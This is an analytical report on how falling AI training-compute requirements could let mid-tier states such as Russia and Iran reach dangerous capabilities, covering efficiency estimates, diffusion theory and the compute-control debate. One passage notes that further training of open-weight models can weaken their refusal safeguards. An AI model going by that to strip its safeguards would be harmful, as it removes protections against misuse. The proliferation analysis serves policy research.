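# Falling compute requirements and when dangerous AI capabilities come within reach of mid-tier states

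## Compute, efficiency and what it means for a capability to be within reach

Training an AI model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, but the amount needed to reach a given level of ability falls every year. As developers find better methods, assemble better data and buy better chips, smaller companies, then universities, then poorer governments become able to build a model that only a handful of companies could have built in 2023. Some of these abilities may be dangerous, and governments that restrict sales of AI chips to countries such as Russia and Iran are counting on a shortage of computing power to hold those countries back. How long the shortage can hold them back depends on how fast the requirement falls, what a state needs besides chips, and whether it has to train a model at all.

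Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, name three technical inputs to AI that skilled people must supply and combine: data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute". They think governments can control compute best, because chips are physical objects from a supply chain that a few firms dominate, while data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy. They also say that algorithmic and hardware progress could undermine this control. If methods spread and keep improving, a state shut out of the chip market needs fewer chips each year to get the same result.

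### Counting the operations

A language model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in and produces text as tokens, fragments that are on average a little shorter than an English word. During training, the developer's computers run huge quantities of text through the model and repeatedly adjust the parameters to improve its predictions of the next token. A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train the model, and inference compute is the computing power needed to run it afterwards.

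A rule of thumb connects these quantities:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per token for each active parameter. Making a prediction takes one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations. Only active parameters count because many recent models use only some of their parameters for any one token. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, for example, has 235 billion parameters, of which about 22 billion are active. Its compute per token is therefore that of a 22-billion-parameter model, although memory still has to hold all 235 billion.

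For a small model with 10 billion active parameters, trained on 1 trillion tokens, the rule gives 6 × 10^10 × 10^12, or 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Running the finished model doesn't adjust the parameters, so it takes only about two operations per active parameter, or 2 × 10^10 FLOP for each token the model reads or writes.

Outsiders use the same rule to estimate how much compute companies have used to train their models. The research institute Epoch AI, which keeps a public database of models, estimates from parameter count and dataset size that Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Dividing that by six times 405 billion gives a training set of about 15.6 trillion tokens. Where a company publishes neither number, Epoch estimates compute from the number of chips and how long they ran if it can, and otherwise from benchmark scores. When Epoch tested the benchmark method on models whose compute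 it knew, the average error was a factor of 2.2, so many published figures for famous models are rough.

The rule also applies only to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code. The model generates attempts at a task, and training reinforces the successful ones. Much of the compute goes into generating those attempts, and a count of pretraining tokens doesn't include it.

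### GPT-4 as a yardstick

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and it has served as a reference point since. "GPT-4-level" means matching the general ability of that first version. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, based on the likely hardware and the length of the run, and labels the estimate low-precision. That is 350 times the small case above. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, can perform about 10^15 operations a second at its peak. If a training run achieves 40 percent of that peak, training GPT-4 would take roughly 1,700 H100s running for a year, or 6,700 running for three months.

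The largest training runs since then have been far bigger. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 24 times the compute used for GPT-4. For 2026, Michael Parekh's newsletter post *AI: AI Loops 101* (2026) repeats a *New York Times* figure of nearly an octillion (10^27) operations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which would be between 40 and 50 times GPT-4's compute.

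However, more capable models do not always take more compute to train. GPT-5 probably took less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), because OpenAI concentrated on the later stages of training and applied them to a smaller model. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP each, as the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). That is less than five times the compute used to train GPT-4, for much more capable models. McCandlish attributed much of the recent improvement to better algorithms. He added that since June Anthropic had recommended lowering the threshold at which regulation applies from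 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, about half of what GPT-4 took.

"Most" allows exceptions, and Anthropic's very largest models may well be above the threshold. Even so, anyone who judges a state's prospects by the size of the largest training runs will probably overestimate how much compute the state needs.

### Why the requirement falls while spending rises

The number of operations needed for a given ability falls as algorithms and data improve. The transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models, is the best-known algorithmic gain, and models with few active parameters are a more recent one. Data improves when developers filter out junk, choose more instructive text, or have a stronger model write some of it. Training a model on the outputs of a stronger one is called distillation, and it lets a follower use less compute by drawing on a model that a leader has already trained.

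The other is the price of an operation. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023. There was almost no growth until mid-2024, then performance per dollar roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. That average describes customers who can order the newest chips. A sanctioned buyer who pays smugglers' margins for older ones may gain much less.

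The two savings multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that in one year better methods halve the operations needed for a capability, while the number of operations a dollar buys rises by a factor of 1.49. The cost of that capability then falls by a factor of 2 × 1.49, to about a third of what it was.

Spending at the frontier has risen even as training has become cheaper. Cheaper training lowers the price of entry (the access effect), but it also raises what a large budget can buy (the performance effect), and the leading companies have used the savings to train more capable models. By Epoch AI's figures, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training them has grown 3.5-fold a year. These figures are roughly consistent, since 3.5 times the money at 1.49 times the compute per dollar gives 5.2 times the compute. Most of the growth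 therefore comes from higher spending, which has paid for more chips running in parallel and for longer training runs. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the scaling since 2018 to the longer runs alone.

Compute budgets are now far larger than they were in 2023. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could complete 23 training runs of GPT-4's size every month as of December 2025.

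If training compute had grown fivefold every year since GPT-4's release, the largest run by autumn 2026 would have used close to 300 times GPT-4's compute, but the largest publicly known run used less than 50 times as much. GPT-4 may have been unusually large for its date. Companies also keep recent totals secret, and they now use much of their compute for experiments and for serving customers.

### Mid-tier states and dangerous capabilities

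A mid-tier state is one with substantial technical capacity but far less AI compute than the United States or China. Russia and Iran are the most important examples, since both have trained engineers, reasons to want the technology, and trouble buying chips. Five American companies held around 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, so no mid-tier state will overtake the frontier by buying that much hardware.

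A mid-tier state may not have to match the frontier to gain a dangerous capability, meaning an ability that could cause large-scale harm if misused, such as carrying out cyberattacks autonomously or helping to make biological weapons. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. That is much weaker than showing that they would. But if a model does get a moderately skilled team past steps where it would otherwise have failed, it remains just as useful to that team after a better model is released. On this view, danger depends on a model's absolute level of ability, so being three years behind the frontier only delays the danger by three years.

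The argument is less convincing where attackers and defenders compete directly. Defenders with a newer model may already have fixed the software vulnerabilities that an attacker could find with an older one, so a state's rank matters in cyber operations, though many organizations are slow to install fixes. Defenders against a pathogen can also use better models, for instance to design vaccines, but they still have to manufacture and distribute what they design. The absolute view therefore seems strongest for biological weapons and weaker for cyberattacks.

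If the absolute view is right, the important date is when the compute requirement falls to what a state can gather. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, took McCandlish's disclosure as bad news for any international agreement that relies on monitoring large computing clusters, since smaller, unmonitored ones might soon be enough. Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. Nesov guessed that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that newer methods save a factor of three. On those guesses, a developer with the newer methods would still need 10^26 FLOP to match it, almost five times GPT-4's total. The calculation also assumes that the developer knows the newest methods, which is a large assumption for Russia or Iran.

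### Three routes to a capability

All of this concerns a state that trains its own model from scratch. It needs the full training compute, the data, the engineers and a margin for failed attempts. In return, it gets a model it fully controls and can reproduce or extend without anyone's permission.

A state can instead build on an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. It then needs training compute only for the tokens it adds. Training Qwen3-235B-A22B on another 10 billion tokens of technical literature would take 6 × 22 billion × 10 billion, or about 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP. GPT-4's training took roughly 16,000 times as much. Further training can also weaken a model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests. The capabilities a state can reach this way depend heavily on which models others publish, since modest extra training will not turn a mediocre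 model into a frontier one.

Running a downloaded model without modifying it takes the least compute. At one byte per parameter, a server with eight H100s can hold all of Qwen3-235B-A22B in memory, and generating a billion tokens with it, the length of several thousand books, takes about 4.4 × 10^19 FLOP. The user needs no training compute, and so benefits from falling training requirements only indirectly, through whoever trained and released the model. Inference compute becomes the constraint, and it can be a serious one. Bengio and colleagues describe large gains on mathematics, software and science problems from letting a model generate many intermediate steps before it answers, which multiplies the tokens per question. Running thousands of copies at once further increases the total compute needed.

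A capability can therefore come within reach of the same state at three different dates. Export controls on chips hinder training from scratch the most and do little to stop a ministry from running one downloaded model on one server.

### Measuring the distance

The lag is the time between the release of a frontier model and the release of a follower that matches it. Measuring it requires a common scale of ability, because any single benchmark stops being informative once the best models score close to 100 percent. Epoch AI maintains such a scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from 41 benchmarks into one number per model. Epoch AI estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, so that a model is expected to score 50 percent on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its ability. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5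 at 150.

Epoch AI's scores from September 2026 put the March 2023 version of GPT-4 at 126 on this scale and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, at 162. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so a follower seven points behind is about half a year behind. The index is much less precise around GPT-4, whose 90 percent interval runs from 121 to 130. At the earlier pace of 6 points a year, those nine points equal a year and a half of progress. The index also measures general ability, so two models with the same score can differ greatly in their knowledge of viruses.

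## Theory of who gains when training gets cheaper

When training gets cheaper, it gets cheaper for both the richest AI company and a sanctioned state, so a falling price does not by itself close the gap between them. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020) examines the same problem for data. It finds that algorithms able to learn from less data would let small firms build products that had been beyond them, but would also improve large firms' products, and a firm with more customers earns more from the same improvement. The paper therefore finds only partly correct the common intuition that such algorithms would expose data-rich companies to competition from smaller ones.

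Pilz, Heim and Brown applied this reasoning to compute in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). The final version appeared at AAAI, a large AI conference, in 2025.

### One improvement, two effects

Their model links an actor's investment in training compute, i, to the performance p of the resulting AI model:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

The inner function f_h gives the number of operations a given sum of money buys, which increases as chips improve. The outer function f_a gives the performance those operations produce, which increases as algorithms improve. Pilz and colleagues use "performance" to mean a direct technical measure, such as how accurately a language model predicts text. They distinguish it from capabilities, the things a model can do in the world, because performance rises smoothly while a capability can appear abruptly once performance passes some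 level.

When a better algorithm raises f_a, reaching a given level of performance takes less investment (the access effect), and a given investment yields better performance (the performance effect). Everyone who can use the algorithm gets both effects. The access effect can be very large. Pilz and colleagues note that the cost of training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

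They then follow three actors: a large investor trying to advance the frontier, a secondary actor such as a company with a moderate budget, and an individual. Each spends a constant amount, all benefit equally from new chips and methods, and each can use only the models it has trained itself. At the start, none of them can reach some "Capability X". The large investor reaches it after the first round of improvements, the secondary actor after the next, and the individual after a later one. By then the large investor has much better models.

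To illustrate the timing with invented figures, suppose that training a model with Capability X costs $3 billion today, and that the cost of any given capability falls by two-thirds each year. A harder Capability Y takes 100 times as much compute as X.

| Actor | Budget for a training run | Reaches X | Reaches Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | $1 billion | year 1.0 | year 5.2 |
| Follower | $100 million | year 3.1 | year 7.3 |
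| Small state | $10 million | year 5.2 | year 9.4 |

If costs fall by a factor g each year, an actor whose budget is R times smaller than the leader's reaches the same capability ln R / ln g years later. With g equal to 3, each tenfold gap in budget adds a delay of 2.1 years, however hard the capability is. The small state, with a budget 100 times smaller, therefore trails the leader by 4.2 years on both X and Y.

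In practice, leaders' budgets grow. If the leader's budget grows 3.5-fold a year from year 1 onwards, about the rate that Epoch AI measured at the frontier, the leader reaches Y in year 3.0 instead of year 5.2. The small state still reaches Y in year 9.4, so the leader's extra spending widens the lag between them from 4.2 years to 6.4 without delaying the small state.

### The interval before a danger spreads

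If dangerous capabilities require high performance, the largest investors will generally discover them first. Pilz and colleagues conclude that governments should oversee those investors especially closely, and should expect the capabilities to spread afterwards even if the investors never release their models. They call the time between discovery and spread the "critical period". In this period, the leading developer can warn governments, software companies can use its better model to find and fix flaws, and regulators can tighten controls on laboratory equipment and synthetic DNA.

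The critical period can be shorter than the lag, because developers may not notice everything a new model can do, and preparation for a danger doesn't start until someone finds it. If the leader in the example takes a year to discover that its model has Capability X, the critical period is 3.2 years instead of 4.2.

A head start also helps much less where attack is inherently easier than defence. Even a very capable model for predicting protein structures might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz want governments to prepare ways to substantially delay the spread of dangerous capabilities in such fields, including tighter control over access to compute.

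Biology also has an exception to the rule that large investors reach new capabilities first. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure predictor, took about 10^20 FLOP to train. That is some 200,000 times less than GPT-4. A state with good biologists and a modest cluster could develop a specialised tool of that size without waiting for general-purpose training to get cheaper.

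### Unequal gains and shortcuts

Pilz and colleagues also relax their other assumptions. The most important one for a sanctioned state is that everyone benefits equally from progress. OpenAI published the architecture, data and methods behind GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023, and several leading companies design their own chips. Suppose the small state in the example learns every new method but can't buy better chips, so its costs halve each year instead of falling to a third. It reaches X in year 8.2, three years late, and Y in about year 15, more than five years late. A slower rate of improvement causes a longer delay for harder capabilities, whereas a one-off cut in the number of chips causes the same delay for all of them.

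Improvements also differ in whom they help. In an essay on the Chinese company DeepSeek, Epoch AI argued that distillation mostly produces an access effect. The design changes in DeepSeek's V3 model should also work at the largest scales, which gives leading developers a reason to spend more.

This theory doesn't apply to models whose weights are released or stolen. If the leader publishes the weights of a model with Capability X, or a spy copies them, the small state has X that same week, whatever its training budget, though it still can't train the next model.

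Performance ceilings help mid-tier states. Systems that read handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, and bigger budgets have barely improved them since. Once the leader reaches a ceiling, the performance effect fades while the access effect continues, so the others catch up.

### The case for convergence

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, think that something like a ceiling applies to language models in general. The three MIT researchers compare a leader whose spending grows exponentially with a "meek" developer on a fixed budget. They measure performance by loss, the average error in predicting the next token, and take the relation between loss and training compute C from earlier experiments:

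L(C) = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The 1.7 is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. Because the exponent is small, halving the rest of the loss takes almost 90 times as much compute.

Gundlach and colleagues assume that hardware gets 1.4 times better per dollar each year and that algorithms get 2.8 times more efficient (other estimates of the second figure differ considerably). The meek developer's effective compute, its raw compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, therefore grows by 1.4 × 2.8, or 3.92 times a year. The leader also raises its investment 3.57-fold, so its effective compute grows 14-fold. If both start with C₀, then after t years the gap in loss is:

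ΔL(t) = 1070 × [(3.92^t × C₀)^(−0.155) − (14^t × C₀)^(−0.155)]

The leader pulls ahead at first, but both terms shrink towards zero, so the gap must eventually close. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at:

t = ln(ln 14 / ln 3.92) / (0.155 × ln 3.57) ≈ 3.3 years

With an older estimate of the exponent, 0.057, the peak comes at nine or ten years instead. Both times are measured from when the meek developer could last afford to train a frontier model.

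For a developer whose budget has stayed at GPT-4's level since March 2023, the formula predicts that the gap will be widest in mid-2026. Even if every assumption holds, the gap then closes slowly, taking about six more years to fall by half.

The size of the gap is a bigger problem. With GPT-4's 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, the formula gives a loss of about 1.83, and the widest gap is only 0.03. But by another formula from Gundlach and colleagues, an ideal observer would need only about 90 tokens, a short paragraph, to tell which of two models that far apart predicts better. They acknowledge that a small difference in average loss can hide a large one in rare and difficult passages. For example, a model has to learn arithmetic to predict the few tokens that contain it.

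*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same MIT group, makes the claim much narrower. It proves that the gap closes on any measure with an upper bound, provided performance never falls as compute (C) rises, because both developers approach the same limit. On a measure without a bound, and with reasonably regular growth, the gap closes only if performance grows more slowly than log log C, which itself grows very slowly. If performance grows with log C, the leader's advantage increases every year.

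The same skill can have a performance ceiling in one use and not in another. A programmer who gives a model one-hour tasks cares about the success rate, which can't exceed 100 percent, and will eventually be content with a cheap model, but one who wants to delegate the longest possible task will always prefer the leader's model. Tucker and colleagues had made a similar point about ceilings, noting that a seemingly trivial increase in reliability, from 99 to 99.9 percent, raises the expected number of tasks completed before the first error from 99 to 999.

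The two theories predict the same date if the danger depends on a model's absolute level of ability, because a state reaches that level once its own effective compute is high enough, whether or not the leader's advantage is still growing. They differ where a state's rank matters, as in cyber operations.

### Frontier progress in 2026

The capabilities of the best AI models show no sign of levelling off. The top score on Epoch AI's capabilities index rose from 150 in August 2025 to almost 159 in March 2026, or nearly 15 points a year. The research organisation METR measures how long a task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on the time the task takes a human. According to the LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons*, that length doubled every seven months on METR's original estimate, but about every three and a half months among the models of 2024 and 2025, which is roughly a tenfold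 increase each year.

Neither result refutes the theorem, since neither measure has an upper bound. Fogelson and colleagues point to evidence that a general index of this kind rises with the logarithm of compute. If so, at the growth rates Gundlach and colleagues use, a developer on a fixed budget would gain between 7 and 8 points a year, about half the frontier's gain of nearly 15. The developer would fall further behind every year but would still pass every level the frontier had passed. The 2026 record does undermine the original paper's suggestion that extra spending would soon buy only a modest advantage.

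The formula also describes models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text, but much recent progress has come from other methods. Gundlach and colleagues said they were uncertain about reinforcement learning and about models that train on their own data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated* dates the faster progress to the arrival of reasoning models, which used more reinforcement learning and more inference compute. A fourth measure, which allows models only five attempts at a coding problem and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions.

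*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the lag of open-weight models behind the leading models at 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability. This small lag is weaker evidence for convergence than it looks, because the developers of open-weight models have not kept their budgets fixed and some of them learn from the leading models' outputs. A state that trains alone on a constant budget would probably do much worse.

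The assumption that progress is shared is even more doubtful. If better algorithms account for much of Anthropic's recent improvement, as McCandlish says, outsiders benefit only as the methods leak or others rediscover them. Fogelson and colleagues reply that any steady shared progress is enough in the long run. That may be true, but a government deciding on chip controls wants to know about the next five years.

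### Restricting the spread or using the delay

Fogelson and colleagues conclude that, for capabilities with a ceiling or a threshold, compute controls can only delay a rival. In the earlier example, cutting the small state's compute tenfold delays it by 2.1 years. How useful that delay is depends on what everyone else does in the meantime.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued that governments should plan around the delay before a new capability spreads. She was responding to a proposal to keep dangerous models from malicious actors indefinitely by tracking chips, guarding model weights and building in safeguards. Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier, where training takes more compute every year, from policies aimed at a fixed capability, which takes less compute every year.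 If the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Restrictions on a fixed AI capability would likewise become more intrusive and less effective.

Toner calls the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer". Developers can lengthen it by delaying open releases, and evaluators can lengthen it by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier. Governments would use the time to screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, speed up vaccine production and help power companies rework their security. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, including Heim, 2024) had already urged governments to reduce the harm a capability causes at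 a given level of spread, since controlling the spread gets harder as the number of developers grows.

The two camps partly agree. Heim and Pilz accept that governments may sometimes need to buy time by limiting irresponsible actors' access to compute, and Toner also favours some delay. Toner concedes, too, that the buffer could be too short, for instance if someone finds a technique that suddenly makes already released models much better at hacking.

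Toner's argument, however, is about terrorists rather than mid-tier states. Toner thinks chip controls are useless against someone with eight GPUs in a basement but much more realistic as a way to limit who can build a world-class cluster. Russia and Iran fall between these cases, and chip controls would probably constrain them more if they trained a model than if they downloaded one.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan are even more skeptical of restriction. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they think nonproliferation can gain a few months at most, and they call it brittle because one breakthrough in cheap training could undo it. They base that estimate largely on the availability of open-weight models and paid access to closed ones. The estimate is fair for a state content to use other people's models, but too short for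 one that wants to train its own.

The first serious test of the buffer idea came in cybersecurity in 2026. In April, through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos, its most capable model for cyber tasks, to a small group of organisations that maintain important software. The UK's AI Security Institute describes the gap between closed and open models as "preparation time" for defenders. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) compares it to a pandemic lockdown, which helps only if someone is making and distributing a vaccine. To use that time, hospitals and water utilities need tools that work with their old equipment and engineers to install them.

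So far defenders have used the time poorly. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports that the new models have sped up finding software flaws but not fixing them, and IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* warns that many systems go unpatched for months or years. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Joshua Saxe objects to restricting access to Mythos because most defenders could not use it, while attackers could download a nearly equivalent open-weight model and run it unmonitored. If the open model was as close to Mythos as Saxe says, restricted access gave a few large organisations a head start and left everyone else worse off.

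Richard Moulange, in *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*, regards biology as a field where causing harm takes much less effort than preventing it. Much of the preparation that Toner, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend therefore concerns physical steps, such as screening DNA orders and tracking dangerous materials. Those measures could stop a private group that has to buy what it needs, but they would do much less against a government with its own laboratories and suppliers. Early detection, protective equipment and fast vaccine production are the useful preparations against such a government, because they work after an attack has begun.

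## Statistical estimates of how fast the required compute falls

If budgets stay constant, a state with a hundredth of the leader's money trails the leader by 4.2 years when costs fall threefold a year, but by only two years when they fall tenfold. Researchers infer the rate of decline from models that companies trained for other purposes. Measuring it directly would mean training a model of the same ability every year with the newest methods and as little compute as possible, and companies have no commercial reason to do that at full scale.

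### Reading a rate off published models

The estimates use each model's training compute, measured performance, and release date. The simplest approach is to pick a level of performance, find the models that reached it over the years, and fit a line to their training compute over time. If the lowest training compute among these models was 10^24 FLOP one year and 2 × 10^23 FLOP the next, the requirement fell fivefold.

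Few models have the same level of performance, however, so the line may run through only a handful of points, and the resulting estimate can be badly wrong. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a survey of these estimates, gives an example. OpenAI's GPT-5 performed similarly to xAI's Grok 4 and came out about a month later, but used about a fifth of the training compute. A line through those two models would imply a fivefold saving every month, or about a 244-million-fold saving (5^12) in a year.

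The other approach fits one equation to all the models, with performance depending on both compute and date. Suppose the fit shows that ten times more compute raises a test score by 10 points, and that a model released a year later with the same compute scores 5 points higher. A year of progress then has the same effect as half of a tenfold increase in compute on a logarithmic scale, which is a factor of √10, so the compute needed for a given score falls by a factor of about 3.2 each year. This approach uses far more of the data, but its estimate will be wrong if the equation is wrong.

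### From image classifiers to language models

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, then at OpenAI, published the best-known early estimate in 2020. They found that training an image classifier to match AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012, took 44 times less compute by 2019, a fall of about 1.7-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* later attributed roughly 45 percent of the progress in image classification to more compute, 45 percent to better algorithms and 10 percent to more data.

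For language models, the standard reference is *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). It relates a model's loss L to its number of parameters N, its number of training tokens D and its year of release Y. With a term for unavoidable loss, E, the equation is:

L = E + (A / N^α) × e^(−α_year × (Y − Y₀)) + (B / D^β) × e^(−β_year × (Y − Y₀))

The two fractions are the errors that come from having too small a model and too little data. A later release date shrinks both, as a larger model and a larger dataset would. Each year of progress has the same effect as multiplying the dataset by e^(β_year/β). The same calculation applies to parameters.

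The central estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given loss falls about threefold a year. When the fit includes E, efficiency doubles every 8.8 months (95 percent interval 4.2 to 18.7 months), which is 2.6-fold a year (1.6 to 7.2). The total usually quoted for 2012 to 2023, 22,000-fold, works out to 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI has since rerun the analysis on updated data. The central estimate stayed at threefold a year, but the interval widened to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold.

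### How developers' choices can bias the estimate

The equation assumes that all developers in a given year are equally good at training models, which is false. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) showed that this assumption can bias the result in either direction.

Whitfill's objection concerns differences between developers within the same year. If the developers with the best methods also use the largest datasets, the fit attributes some of the methods' gains to the data and underestimates progress. But a developer with better methods might instead stop at a modest dataset because it can already beat its rivals. Large datasets then look less useful than they are, and the fit overestimates progress. A separate problem is that later models have also used more compute, so any fit has trouble separating the effects of compute and release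 date. That mainly makes the estimate imprecise.

To see how much this could matter, Whitfill simulated models using the dataset sizes and dates from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, with a true rate of progress of 45 percent a year. The estimated rate was 16.5 percent when the correlation between dataset size and hidden quality was 0.5, and 93 percent when the correlation was −0.5. The exact numbers depend on how much developers differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

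Some evidence suggests that the published rate of progress is actually biased upwards. Experiments that hold methods constant put β, the exponent for the benefit of more data, at around 0.37, but *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates about 0.04. The rate of progress is β_year divided by β, so Whitfill's first-pass estimate is that the published rate is nine times too high. Correcting for this divides the exponent by nine, so a threefold yearly gain would shrink to 3^(1/9), or 1.13-fold.

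That would completely change the outlook for mid-tier states, but it is probably too drastic. Whitfill stresses that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons, and the original paper attributes the difference to the size of the models in its dataset. At a gain of 13 percent a year, efficiency would have less than doubled in the five years after GPT-3. Yet OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 and does much better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Epoch AI infers from this comparison that efficiency grew two- to fivefold a year. Training towards such exams may account for some of that gain, but hardly all of it.

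### Estimates from benchmark scores

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used capability scores instead of loss. Their method also underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index. From 1,324 results for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, they computed one capability score C for each model, and then related it to training compute F:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k is the benefit of more compute, and b is the quality of a model's algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

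To find k, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes within each of three families, Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1. Meta built the models in each family the same way, so differences in method cannot distort k in the way Whitfill described. The average k was 0.168. b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, excluding distilled ones. The central estimate is therefore that the required compute falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

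However, k is estimated from only twelve models, all from one company. The LLaMA 2 family alone gives a fourfold yearly saving, and the LLaMA 3.1 family gives twentyfold. Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference and are more suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result. Including their intervals, the estimates for the three families range from no saving to fiftyfold. When Ho and colleagues instead followed the models with the best algorithms and data at each date, whether or not they were the most capable, the central estimate rose to ninefold. Both versions assume that a new method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs, which experiments have called into question.

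The highest estimates are for catch-up progress, the rate at which the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability falls. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a headline estimate of 60-fold a year, while the median of its fitted lines is 16-fold. Scher's forecast for the following year was about 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to 200-fold.

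| Source | What it tracks | Yearly saving in compute | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | none given |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Loss in text prediction | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues | Most capable models | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues | Models with the best methods | 9-fold | 3 to 40 |
| MIRI | Catching up, median line | 16-fold | 2 to 200 (around the 20-fold forecast) |

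### Why the estimates differ

Some of the spread in these estimates comes from measuring different things. Text-prediction loss covers only pretraining, while benchmark scores also capture some of the later training. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the first reasoning models alone brought a roughly tenfold efficiency gain on hard science and mathematics questions. But companies publish little about how much compute later training takes, so nobody can fit a reliable trend to it.

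The estimates also depend on the choice of test. Synthetic training data that consists mostly of computer code will save more compute on a programming test than on a history exam. Developers also train for the benchmarks people care about, and benchmark questions leak into training data. A later model may therefore match an earlier model's score with less compute but be less useful.

Catching up is also easier than leading because a follower can distil, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019, kept 97 percent of the performance of its teacher, BERT, with 3 percent of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT. Only a state that can get a strong model's outputs can save compute this way.

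Epoch AI's survey, written by a contributor to *Algorithmic progress in language models*, gives a current guess that the total saving is about tenfold a year, including later training, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. It also gives a reason to doubt that such a rate can be extended over many years. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so tenfold a year would make the newer recipe about a million times more efficient, although the two designs are not very different. Much of the gain could come from better data, or from a few old innovations that save more compute as training runs grow.

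A range of threefold to tenfold therefore seems reasonable for the leading companies, with sixfold in the middle, but the true value could well fall outside it.

### From operations to dollars

Chips improve more slowly than methods. A cautious long-run estimate is that the number of operations a dollar buys grows 30 percent a year, doubling every 2.6 years. Gundlach and colleagues assumed 40 percent a year. The recent rate is higher, at 49 percent, but the switch to Blackwell chips pushed it up.

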